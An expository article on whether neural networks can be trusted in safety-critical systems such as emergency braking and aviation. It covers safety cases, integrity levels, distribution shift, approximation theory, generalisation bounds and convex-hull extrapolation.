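# Neural networks in safety-critical systems: how well they handle many-valued, novel and incompletely specified inputs

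## The argument for neural networks in safety-critical systems

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values come from examples instead of from a programmer. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, and the units of one layer feed those of the next. In symbols the whole is f(x; w), where x is the input (the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, say) and w is the set of weights. Developers train a network by collecting inputs x₁, x₂, … with their correct answers y₁, y₂, … and running an algorithm that adjusts w until the total error

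E(w) = Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

is small, where L measures how far an answer lies from the correct one. The finished program contains no written rule for each case. Nabney, Paven and colleagues, in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, which came out in 2000, compared the software that trains and runs a network to a compiler, and the fitted weights to machine code. An inspector can check the compiler-like part in the ordinary way. Everything specific to the task sits in the weights, and people find those far harder to interpret than source code.

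A system is safety-critical if its failure can harm people or the environment. Industry has used neural networks, or proposed to use them, in flight control, medical diagnosis, process plants and road vehicles. A pedestrian detector, for example, is a network that receives each image from a car's camera and reports where in the image there are people. Suppose that its reports go to an automated emergency braking system, which overrides the driver when a collision is near. A missed pedestrian can then mean a death, and a pedestrian reported on an empty road can mean hard braking in front of a lorry. Rueß and Burton (2022) use emergency braking as their example in *Safe AI*, and they write its safety condition as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the set of situations that engineers know to be safe and EB is the braking manoeuvre. The condition means that braking must never lead from a situation in S to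 one outside it. But the braking system relies on the detector's reports to identify the situation, so a proof about EB does little to show that the car is safe if those reports are wrong.

### Safety cases, assessors and integrity levels

Nobody can show that a safety-critical system will never fail, so its makers offer a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) takes its definition of a safety case from the British Defence Standard 00-55, which asks for a "reasoned justification based on objective evidence". An assessor, who may be a regulator or work for a company such as Lloyd's Register, judges whether the safety case is sound.

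Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how engineers extend the safety argument for a whole vehicle to a single network. Engineers begin with the vehicle's hazards, work out how each component could contribute to them, and set safety requirements for each component, such as a pedestrian detector. Independent testers then check the component against its requirements for the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is to work and for which its makers claim safety. For the detector, these might be town streets, speeds up to 50 km/h, day and night, and rain but no snow. The safety case does not cover the car outside that domain.

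The required level of safety depends on what the function protects against. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns safety functions an integrity level from 1 to 4, which limits how often they may fail dangerously. For a function that works continuously or is needed more than once a year, level 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or fewer than one in about eleven years of operation. Level 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, or fewer than one in about 11,400 years. The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says in its guidance on control systems that nobody may claim a rate below 10⁻⁹. If an operator claims a rate below 10⁻⁵, the guidance classes the system as safety-related, and it must meet the full requirements for such systems.

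A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour allows one dangerous failure in about ten billion images. A single misread image is seldom a dangerous failure, because the next image arrives a thirtieth of a second later, and the car industry uses its own adaptation of the standard, ISO 26262. Even so, 99.9 per cent accuracy alone does not show that a detector is close to meeting an integrity level.

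### Three claims

*Developing Artificial Neural Networks for Safety Critical Systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) lists the benefits that attract industry to neural networks. A network can learn a task for which nobody can write a complete algorithm at the outset, or in which the relation between inputs and outputs is poorly understood. It can handle novel inputs by generalising, which means giving correct outputs for inputs that were not among its training examples. It can outperform other methods, particularly in pattern recognition and function approximation, and it is often faster and uses less memory. An assessor can measure speed and memory use. The other benefits, together with what later writers added about images and sound, form an argument of three claims that are harder to check.

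One argument for neural networks is that they can carry out safety functions that conventional software cannot, because they can handle inputs made up of thousands of values. The premise is that some safety functions depend on signals, such as camera images, in which no single value means anything by itself. Engineers cannot write rules for such values directly, and if they first reduce the image to a few hand-chosen features, they may discard information that mattered. A network learns its own features from the raw values during training. *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (Adler, Akram and colleagues, 2019) makes nearly the same claim, that networks "can process complex data structures such as images and voice as input" and so meet requirements that traditionally engineered algorithms have trouble with.

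In an engine controller that Nabney and colleagues assessed, the conventional design took ignition timing and fuel volume from look-up tables indexed by load, speed, temperature and other variables, each typically divided into 16 bands. Engineers filled the cells through laborious experiments on a running engine, left many empty, and had the software interpolate between the measured points. A table over three such variables has 16³ = 4,096 cells, and one over six has nearly 17 million. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 variables, far too many for a look-up table. The project aimed to replace the interpolation with a neural network even for the engine, where a table was still feasible.

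This argument is good as far as it goes. It shows that a network may be the only candidate for a task, and the successes that Adler and colleagues name (object detection, speech recognition, translation, board and video games) show that it can be a strong one. But developers rate all of these by average performance, whereas an integrity level limits dangerous failures. A network with an excellent average can still make its few errors where they are most dangerous.

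Almost every input to a system in the open world is new; for example, no two camera images are identical. A programmer has to foresee each kind of case and write code for it, whereas a network responds to a new input according to its similarity to the examples it has learned. Proponents conclude that networks respond properly to cases nobody showed them. Kurd, Kelly and Austin write that networks "have the ability to operate in unpredictable and changing environments", and give this as a reason for wanting to certify them. Rueß and Burton write that AI-based systems in general can adapt to "changing and even unforeseen situations". A few pages later, however, they write that neural networks "are usually not robust with unseen inputs". These statements can both be true if "unforeseen" and "unseen" mean different things, so an assessor's conclusion depends heavily on which meaning the assessor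 has in mind.

Neural networks also let developers build a component without fully specifying what it should do. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values so that the definition includes a child under an umbrella, a man in a wheelchair and a woman lying in the road, but excludes a figure on an advertising poster. People can, however, mark the pedestrians in photographs, and training then finds a function that agrees with their marks. Nabney and colleagues observe that in neural computing "a precise functional specification is not possible at the start of development", and they advise using networks only where an efficient algorithmic solution is impossible or impractical. They use a model of a marine engine to show how neural and conventional development differ. A conventional developer derives equations from the physics and programs their solution, in principle without ever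 touching an engine, whereas a developer who uses a network takes measurements from an engine and fits the weights to them.

The weak point in this argument is that training replaces a specification only as a guide for the programmer. An assessor also needs a specification to check the product against. Rueß and Burton note that certification regimes require correct and complete specifications before operation, and they use "semantic gap" to mean the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have managed to specify. In practice, the training data fill that gap, which is why Nabney and colleagues say that the data become part of the program and need the same control as other project documents. The data must also be representative of the problem, and Nabney and colleagues add that few objective statistical tests exist for this. Kurd, Kelly and Austin reject an earlier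 development process for safety-critical networks partly because it required a complete specification at the start, when the lack of one was the main reason for training a network.

### What "novel" can mean

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. Developers often assume that test data and operational data come from it too, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. Under that assumption, a new input is novel only in the mild sense that it is another draw from the same distribution. Inputs that are novel in a stronger sense matter at least as much for safety. They may come from conditions inside the operational design domain that the training data barely cover, or from outside the domain.

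Hodge and colleagues describe three nested regions. W is everything the system could meet, C is the operational design domain, and M is the part of C that the trained model adequately represents. Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign falls outside C. A rare European sign falls inside C but outside M, because the developers could collect only a handful of training images of it. M also contains regions, labelled B, where the fault lies in the model or its training. For instance, the developers may have chosen the training settings that gave the best overall score and ended up with a model that never learned one particular sign.

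| Sense of "novel" | Region | Traffic-sign detector | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sample from the training distribution | M | A common European sign in a new photograph | An adult on a pavement at noon, in a street absent from the training set |
| Condition inside the operational design domain that the data barely cover | C outside M | A rare European sign | A person on crutches crossing in heavy rain at dusk |
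| Condition outside the operational design domain | W outside C | A Chinese sign | Anyone on a snow-covered road |

Developers usually test generalisation by holding back some of the examples they collected, training on the rest, and counting the errors on the held-back part. This mainly tests inputs from the top row. Inputs from the middle row are rare in the test for the same reason that they are rare in training, and inputs from the bottom row do not appear at all. Even for the top row, the average over the held-back examples can look fine while the network fails on one kind of sign every time, as the patches marked B illustrate. The claim about novel inputs is therefore ambiguous, because "novel" can mean new examples from a familiar source or inputs from unfamiliar conditions. Most of the evidence concerns the first meaning, but the claim appeals to safety engineers because of the second.

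An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training distribution never or almost never produces. Such an input can still be inside the operational design domain. Engineers define that domain in writing, but the training distribution depends on what the data collectors happened to gather, and no document records its limits. The person on crutches is inside the domain but, for practical purposes, outside the distribution. An assessor who reads "day and night, rain but no snow" learns what the makers promise, but not where M ends.

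The inputs a network meets in use can also differ from those in its training data, which is called distribution shift. A detector can therefore become less reliable even though its weights have not changed. One common form is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The causes they list include weather beyond what the designers anticipated and equipment faults, such as a camera that produces blurred images or a loose mounting that vibrates. They also list sampling bias, which arises because some of the data one would want are too dangerous or too expensive to collect.

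The textbook meaning of extrapolation is prediction outside the region that contains the training points. Nabney and colleagues regard that definition as inaccurate and hard to measure when there is more than one input dimension. They define it by density instead, so that a network interpolates where training data are dense and extrapolates where they are sparse. Sparse data leave the fitted function almost unconstrained. A system is brittle if it works well within some bounds but fails readily outside them. A network can become brittle by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in use. For example, if nearly everyone in the training photographs stood on a zebra crossing, a network could reach a low error by responding to the stripes.

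All of this was known twenty-five years ago. The other system that Nabney and colleagues assessed, Questar, used a neural network to detect sleep disorders from electrical recordings of the brain. It did in ten seconds what took a person about an hour, and its developers had tested it thoroughly, with 7,200 samples. The assessors nonetheless found that Questar tended to classify unfamiliar data as "wakefulness", that no part of the system checked for such data, and that the error bars meant to show when an output was uncertain did not generalise well. Nobody knew how a different type of recorder would affect the results. Clinicians used Questar as a diagnostic aid, so a trained person interpreted its output before it could affect the patient.

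### Why the networks stayed in advisory roles

That arrangement was typical. In an advisory role, the network makes a suggestion and someone else makes the decision that could do harm. The 2003 and 2007 papers both describe networks as confined to such roles. Kurd and Kelly say this was because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. They accepted that networks performed well, but objected that researchers at the time aimed at better performance and mistook it for safety. Developers combined several differently trained networks and obtained very low error rates, or attached error bars to the outputs. In each case the assessor still faced a black box, with no account of which hazards the network could cause and what prevented them. IEC 61508 offered little beyond a mention of an external monitor called a "safety bag".

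Limiting a neural network to an advisory role introduces the risk of human error. When a safety function depends on a person acting, HSE counts that person as part of the safety-related system, and assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action about one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to one in a hundred. An emergency braking system cannot be limited to advising the driver, because its purpose is to act when the driver is too late.

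Kurd and Kelly wanted neural networks to be used in what they called highly dependable roles, and they set out what a safety case would have to establish first. They used Goal Structuring Notation, which draws an argument as a tree of claims. The top claim, G1, is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its safety-critical context, and four criteria support this claim.

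G2 concerns the function that the network has learned. The 2003 version required the network's input-output mapping to be correct, and the 2007 version required it to be safe. The new wording allows for incomplete knowledge, since nobody can check whether a mapping is correct without being able to write down the target function. Both versions allow the network to cover only part of the target function, provided that the developers have found and dealt with the hazards in that part. A pedestrian detector that recognises people only within 40 metres might pass, if the braking system never relied on it beyond that distance. G2 should exclude failures such as a wrong output for a valid input, or an output that fluctuates over a series of inputs, as when a detector misses a pedestrian in every third image. Kurd and Kelly did not think that testing the network's outputs would be enough to satisfy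 G2. They asked for analysis of the individual units and weights, so that the assessor could see how the network produces the function.

G3 requires the network's observable behaviour to be predictable and repeatable. A network that keeps learning may forget what it once got right. For example, a detector retrained for snow may become worse at detecting children in rain. One remedy that Kurd and Kelly mention is to allow learning during development and forbid it in service. This keeps the safety case valid but gives up the adaptability that was part of the reason for using a neural network.

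G4 requires the network to tolerate faults in its inputs. The 2003 paper defines a fault as any input outside the specified set, so G4 covers novel inputs in the strongest sense. The network must detect and suppress such inputs, or else remain in a safe state. This is much weaker than the claim that networks respond properly to novel inputs. A system could meet G4 by recognising that a Chinese traffic sign was outside its specified set, even if it could not interpret the sign. Kurd and Kelly regarded G4 as optional, depending on the application.

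G5, finally, requires that the network produce no hazardous output, whatever the state of the input. For this they accepted black-box methods, such as fixed bounds on the output or a monitor, a separate component that checks a network's inputs or outputs and triggers a safe response. These methods suit a network that sets a valve or a rudder, because an engineer can say which positions are dangerous. They are much less useful for a pedestrian detector. Either output, "person ahead" or "nobody ahead", can be harmless in one scene and dangerous in another, so a monitor would have to detect pedestrians itself to identify the dangerous outputs.

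Kurd, Kelly and Austin also proposed a kind of network that might meet the criteria. Experts write what they know as if-then rules, an algorithm turns the rules into an initial network, and training refines it. Another algorithm then extracts the refined rules so that safety engineers can examine them for hazards, which meets the demand that the network's workings be open to inspection. The scheme suits problems whose inputs are named quantities, such as temperature or blood pressure, that an expert can write rules about. A camera image supplies ten thousand numbers that have no such names, so the safety argument was most readily available for the tasks where the claim about many-valued inputs matters least. Kurd, Kelly and Austin recognised a trade-off between performance and safety, and Kurd and Kelly had warned in 2003 that the constraints that make a safety argument possible could restrict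 the network too much.

Hessami and Sutherland (2019) reported in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* that networks were moving into real-time executive action in autonomous vehicles and automated process control, although proof that they were acceptably safe there was "considered impossible in the current state of the art". Adler and colleagues searched the literature in September 2018, found 885 papers and kept 43 that dealt with making networks fit for safety-critical use or reported problems with networks on which safety directly depended. From these they drew ten recurring challenges and 54 engineering methods, but no agreed set of practices that an assessor could require. In their view, engineers can either build a conventional supervisor around the network, which takes it off the safety-critical path, or try to make the network itself good enough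 to stay on that path.

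## Theory: learning functions of many inputs from samples

A neural network in a safety-critical system has to give correct outputs for untested inputs, because people can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Mathematicians have studied when this is possible for the mildest kind of novelty, new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Their results explain fairly well how a network can handle inputs with thousands of values, but have been much less useful for estimating how often a particular network will be wrong.

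### Why a table cannot do the job

The engine controller's look-up tables work because a few variables with 16 bands each produce a manageable number of cells. By contrast, there are 256¹⁰²⁴, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 grey levels. Nobody could store a table with a cell for each image, let alone fill it. Coarser measurement hardly helps, because there would still be about 10³⁰⁸ images if each pixel could only be black or white.

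The engine's software also interpolated across empty cells. Interpolation fails too when there are many inputs, because even the nearest measurements are far away. Suppose measurements are spread evenly through a cube with one dimension per input, and an engineer estimates the function at a point from the 1 per cent of measurements in a smaller cube around it. The smaller cube is 10 per cent as wide as the whole with two inputs, 63 per cent with ten, and 99.6 per cent with 1,024. At that last width, it covers almost the full range of brightness for each pixel. The number of measurements needed to keep them close together grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten along each axis makes 100 for two inputs and 10¹⁰²⁴ for 1,024. Mathematicians call this the curse of dimensionality.

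### What a network can represent

George Cybenko proved the best-known theorem about what networks can compute, in *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function* (1989). He considered sums of the form

G(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

A network with one hidden layer computes G(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where unit j has input weights wⱼ, a constant bⱼ and an output weight αⱼ, and σ is a fixed non-linear curve, typically S-shaped. By the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function f of inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε > 0, some finite sum of this form satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every such input.

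The universal approximation theorem gives little reason to trust networks, though people sometimes cite it as one. A look-up table with small enough cells can also approximate any continuous function, so the theorem doesn't show that networks are better than tables. It sets no limit on the number of units needed, which might be as impractically large as the number of cells. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training will find them or how many examples that would take.

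Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, supplied the missing limit on the number of units, for functions that do not oscillate too much. Write f as a combination of waves, with f̃(ω) the strength of the wave at frequency ω, and define

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̃(ω)| dω.

C_f weights each wave in proportion to its frequency, so it is small for a function that varies gently and large or infinite for one that oscillates rapidly. If C_f is finite, then for every n some network with n units has a mean squared error of at most (2rC_f)²/n, where r is the greatest distance of an input from the origin. This bound falls as 1/n for any number of inputs.

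Polynomials, splines and Fourier series do not have this property. They add up n functions that the engineer fixes in advance, and only the multiplier of each is adjustable. Barron proved that, for the same class of target functions with d inputs, no choice of n fixed functions can guarantee a squared error of smaller order than (1/n)^(2/d). Cutting the error to a hundredth takes a hundred times as many units in a network, but about ten billion times as many fixed functions when d is 10, and 10¹⁰²⁴ times as many when d is 1,024.

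The difference arises because training can adjust each unit of a network to the directions in which the target function varies, whereas a fixed set of functions has to cover all of the exponentially many directions beforehand. Barron's proof of the 1/n rate treats f as an average over infinitely many possible units and draws n of them at random. The error then shrinks as it does in an opinion poll, where precision depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

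This is the best theoretical support for the claim about many-valued inputs, but Barron acknowledged its limits. The bound can still depend heavily on the number of inputs, d, because C_f may grow exponentially with d. He gave many examples in which C_f grows only like d or √d, but ordinary smoothness does not guarantee this. Nobody can calculate C_f for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write down the function. The bound also applies to the average error over inputs, so the error at any one input may be large. Barron did not know of an algorithm that provably finds the weights in a reasonable time. He wrote that he had escaped the curse of dimensionality in the accuracy of approximation, "but not in terms of computational complexity".

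The error also depends on the amount of data, because N examples have to determine all of the roughly nd weights in a network with n units and d inputs. Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (1994) shows that with the best choice of n, the expected squared error is of order C_f √((d/N) log N). Here the number of inputs is under a square root instead of in an exponent. For d = 1,024, getting the square root down to 0.01 takes about 200 million examples, which is a large but conceivable number.

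### Why real tasks can be learnable

Barron had to assume something about the target function. Every result of this kind needs such an assumption because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in its best-known form in 1996. Three pixels, each black or white, can form eight images. If a developer knows the correct label, "yes" or "no", for six of them, the other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever a program predicts for those two, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth. Its average score is one half, the same as random guessing. The theorem shows that, for any number of inputs, every learning algorithm does equally well on inputs outside its training set when averaged over all possible labellings.

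Nearly all of those labellings look like random noise, so the theorem is no reason to expect networks to fail at real tasks. It does mean that a network beats chance on new inputs only if the task has some regularity and the training procedure favours functions with that regularity. An assessor cannot establish by mathematics alone that both conditions hold for pedestrians, so the evidence has to come from the task itself.

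Many researchers believe that the relevant regularity is low-dimensional structure in natural data, an idea known as the manifold hypothesis. A 32 by 32 image with randomly chosen grey levels will almost certainly look like static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and within that part they vary in relatively few ways. Suppose a fixed camera films one person walking along a straight path while nothing else changes. Hundreds of pixel values change from frame to frame, but the distance walked determines them all, so the images lie along a curve in a space of 1,024 dimensions. If the light can also fade and the person can turn round, the images lie on a three-dimensional surface. A learner that exploits such a surface may need data in proportion to its few dimensions rather than the number of pixels.

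Images of a real street certainly vary in more than three dimensions, since each additional person adds a position, a posture and a set of clothes. The structure also depends on the conditions in which the images are taken. Falling snow or a cracked lens changes images in directions in which the training data never varied, and the argument gives no reason to expect correct outputs for those images.

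### What a test set can guarantee

None of this yields an error rate for a finished network. For that, theorists study the generalisation gap. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defines it in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning as

G = |E_out − E_in|,

where E_in is the error on the training data and E_out is the expected error in operation. A generalisation bound states that G is below some ε with probability greater than 1 − δ, the probability being over the possible sets of data that the developers might have drawn.

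The simplest bound comes from held-back examples alone. If a finished network gets a fraction Ê of m such examples wrong, and E is its true error rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|Ê − E| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

For 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05, so m = ln(40)/(2ε²). Estimating the error rate to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 examples, and estimating it to within 0.0001 takes about 184 million. Each extra decimal place requires a hundred times as many examples. When a test finds no errors, a sharper calculation is possible, and claims of very low failure rates rely on it. The formula doesn't include the number of inputs or weights, so it holds for a network with any number of either.

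The examples must be independent of one another. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 18,400 of them in about ten minutes, but if they all show the same street and the same four pedestrians, they carry far less information than images of 18,400 separate scenes. The developers must also settle on the network before the test. EASA warns that if they retrain it after disappointing results, the test set may no longer be valid and they may need a new one.

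### What the network's size can guarantee

A bound computed from the training examples would avoid the need for a large test set, but it must account for the developers' use of those examples to choose the network. If they pick the best of k networks by their scores on the same m examples, one of them may have scored well by luck, and the chance of a misleading score rises to as much as 2k exp(−2mε²). Training amounts to making such a choice among all possible settings of the weights. The next table applies the formula to 50,000 examples at 95 per cent confidence.

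| What the developers chose from | Greatest difference between measured and true error rate |
|---|---|
| One network, fixed beforehand | 0.006 |
| 1,000 networks | 0.01 |
| All networks that a file of 180 bytes can describe | 0.10 |
| All networks that a file of 4,500 bytes can describe | 0.50 |
| All settings of 1,649,402 weights of 32 bits each | 19 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 19 is true and useless. Theorists call such a bound vacuous.

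More refined measures of a family of networks run into the same trouble. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way with two labels. EASA quotes a bound in which the gap is at most

√[(d_VC log(2N/d_VC) + log(1/δ)) / N],

where d_VC is the VC dimension and N the number of training examples. When d_VC equals N, this permits a gap of about 0.83. Large networks easily reach that point.

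Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained ordinary image classifiers without changing any settings. Training took only slightly longer than usual, although they had expected it to stall because the photographs no longer had any connection to their labels. The table gives their results for two networks trained without any technique to discourage memorising.

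| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three fully connected layers | 1,735,178 | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three fully connected layers | 1,735,178 | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorised the training set when its labels were random, but then did no better than guessing on new examples. Zhang and colleagues also found that a larger network could fit random labels from 1,000 categories to more than a million ImageNet photographs with 95.2 per cent accuracy. Networks could also fit labels to images of random noise.

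A bound that depends only on the type of network, the number of weights, the training algorithm and the number of examples has the same value for true labels as for random ones. It must be at least 90 percentage points to cover the gap with random labels, so it is at least 90 points for true labels too, where the actual gap was 14. Zhang and colleagues showed that this rules out useful bounds based on VC dimension and on two other standard measures, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability. The two networks in the table also have almost the same number of weights and the same perfect training score, yet one is far better on new photographs, so size is evidently a poor guide to generalisation.

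The usual explanation was regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of each photograph. The small Inception network's test accuracy was 85.75 per cent without these two techniques and 89.05 per cent with both, so most of its success had another source. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent networks from memorising random labels, although AlexNet failed to fit them when large weights were penalised. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a network generalises well even though the set of functions it can learn is not simple.

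### Bounds for the network that training produced

One way round the problem is to measure the complexity of the trained network itself rather than of every network that training could have produced. The rows for small files in the first table show the principle. If a developer can compress a trained network into a file of 180 bytes, using a code chosen before seeing the data, the number of weights it started with no longer matters. A network that has memorised random labels does not compress so well, because the file would have to contain the labels. A compression bound can therefore distinguish the two cases in the random-label experiment. But the original weights take up 6.6 megabytes, and it is hard to reduce them to a few kilobytes without ruining the network.

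PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea. Before training, the developer chooses a probability distribution P over possible networks, called the prior. Training then produces a distribution Q concentrated on networks that fit the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_out(Q) ≤ E_in(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

The term KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved Q from the prior P, and it is small if the prior already gave reasonable probability to networks like the final ones. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that the bound depends only on the network's probability under the prior and its performance on the training data, not on how developers arrived at the network.

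Researchers have used these methods to obtain non-vacuous bounds for some very large networks. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the first for language models, the largest with more than 800 million weights, and found that larger models compressed better and so had better bounds. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), those models were compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text, and the best bounds for image classifiers likewise required heavy changes to training. The 2024 paper counted each token (a word or piece of a word) as a data point, whereas earlier work had counted whole documents. This made N far larger and gave non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. The 2026 paper on reinforcement learning compresses only the changes that the final stage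 of training makes to a model, which are much smaller than the model itself.

Other recent work questions whether generalization bounds should be based on a network's weights. In many networks, a unit outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Multiplying all the weights leading into such a unit by ten and dividing those leading out of it by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but may considerably change a PAC-Bayes bound computed from the weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) asks whether accounting for this redundancy helps, and *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) considers the quality of the network's learned representation instead of its weights. Earlier, *Generalization bounds* (2020) found that a PAC-Bayes bound based on the network's function did significantly better than bounds based on its weights. The paper set seven requirements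 for a good bound and, by its own assessment, clearly met four.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, still describe bounds for deep learning as "typically vacuous, not computable or restricted to specific model classes". They use a surrogate, a second model that does have a good bound. If the surrogate is wrong on at most 5 per cent of inputs and the original network disagrees with it on at most 2 per cent, the original is wrong on at most 7 per cent. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so developers can do it on far more images than they could label.

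Even the best of these bounds are far too loose for an assessor to use as evidence that a system meets an integrity level. Even with no penalty for complexity, the square-root form of the PAC-Bayes bound would need well over 100 million examples to come within 0.0001 of the true error rate. The research has made it much clearer why large networks generalise, but a test set is still necessary.

### What aviation hoped to gain

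Regulators took an interest in these bounds because aircraft certification depends on guarantees made before an aircraft flies. Between 2019 and 2021, EASA ran two joint projects, called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight control software. The first studied a network that guides a landing by camera, and the second a network that spots other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe the plan in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. Developers would establish a performance guarantee for unseen data during training and testing, make sure that it still held once the network was transferred to the aircraft's own computer, and use it in the safety assessment of the whole system, along with monitoring and filtering of the network's outputs. If a bound had supplied the guarantee,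 a safety engineer could have treated the network much like any other part with a known failure rate. EASA's *VTOL Symposium 2020* (2020), a presentation to the industry, calls the generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of the approach.

EASA's 2024 concept paper therefore asks applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" and then check them on a test set. But it reports, based on the first CoDANN project, that bounds for large models are often too large to be useful unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. Until sharper bounds are available, it allows applicants to use bounds computed from the test set, which must then be large. This concession is sensible because an applicant with enough test data to check a theoretical bound already has most of what a test-set bound requires.

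A later project for EASA tested the bounds on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) found that the bounds could be precise for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for deep networks. Camera images generally call for deep networks, so the theoretical guarantee is weakest for the inputs that were the main reason to use a network. *MLEAP* also points out that an accuracy of 95 per cent does not show how the errors are distributed. If one image in 500 shows a wheelchair user and the detector misses them all, its error rate rises by only 0.002, well within the tolerance that 18,400 test images can provide.

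Every bound in this section, whether from a test set, the VC dimension, compression or PAC-Bayes, rests on the closed-world assumption that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the data behind the bound. If all 18,400 test images show streets in daylight, Hoeffding's inequality gives no information about the error rate at night. More test images from the same source would only make the daylight estimate more precise. Theorists have derived bounds that allow for a difference between the two distributions, but these need some measure of how large the difference is. Any guarantee on unseen data requires the inputs to fit the distribution identified during development, which Cima and colleagues call "an essential prerequisite", and they therefore want the aircraft to check this while the network is running.

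## Theory: predictions outside the training data

A guarantee based on daylight images does not apply at night, but a network given a night image still produces an output. Theorists have worked out how certain kinds of network behave far from their training data, and for which tasks their outputs stay correct there. Their definitions of "outside the training data" differ, and how useful a result is to an assessor depends largely on the definition used.

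### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points consists of the points and all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins at those points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) say that a network interpolates if a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolates if it lies outside. They argue that networks almost never interpolate when inputs have more than about 100 values, although people often explain the success of networks by their ability to interpolate.

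The argument starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. It concerns N points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions, and one more point drawn the same way. As d grows, the probability that the extra point lies in the convex hull of the others tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. The threshold is about 10¹³ samples for d = 100 and about 10¹⁵¹ for an image of 32 by 32 pixels.

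New photographs can still fall outside the hull of the training data even if photographs lie near a surface of few dimensions, as the manifold hypothesis suggests, rather than filling a ball evenly. If all the data lie on a circle, which has one dimension, the hull of the training points is a polygon with its corners on the circle, and every new point on the circle falls just outside it. Balestriero and colleagues simulated a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions, and found that the number of samples needed for new points to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially. The growth depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing all the data, not on the dimension of the curve.

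They also passed real images through ResNet18, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and recorded the 512 values it computes internally for each image. They then picked 10, 20 or 30 of those values at random and counted how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

| Test images | Inside the hull, 10 values | 20 values | 30 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
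| CIFAR (small colour photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The ImageNet row used a million training images, and 30 values were still enough to put 99 per cent of the test images outside.

Networks classify test photographs well even though nearly all of those photographs lie outside the convex hull of the training data. Extrapolation in this sense is therefore no reason to reject a network's output.

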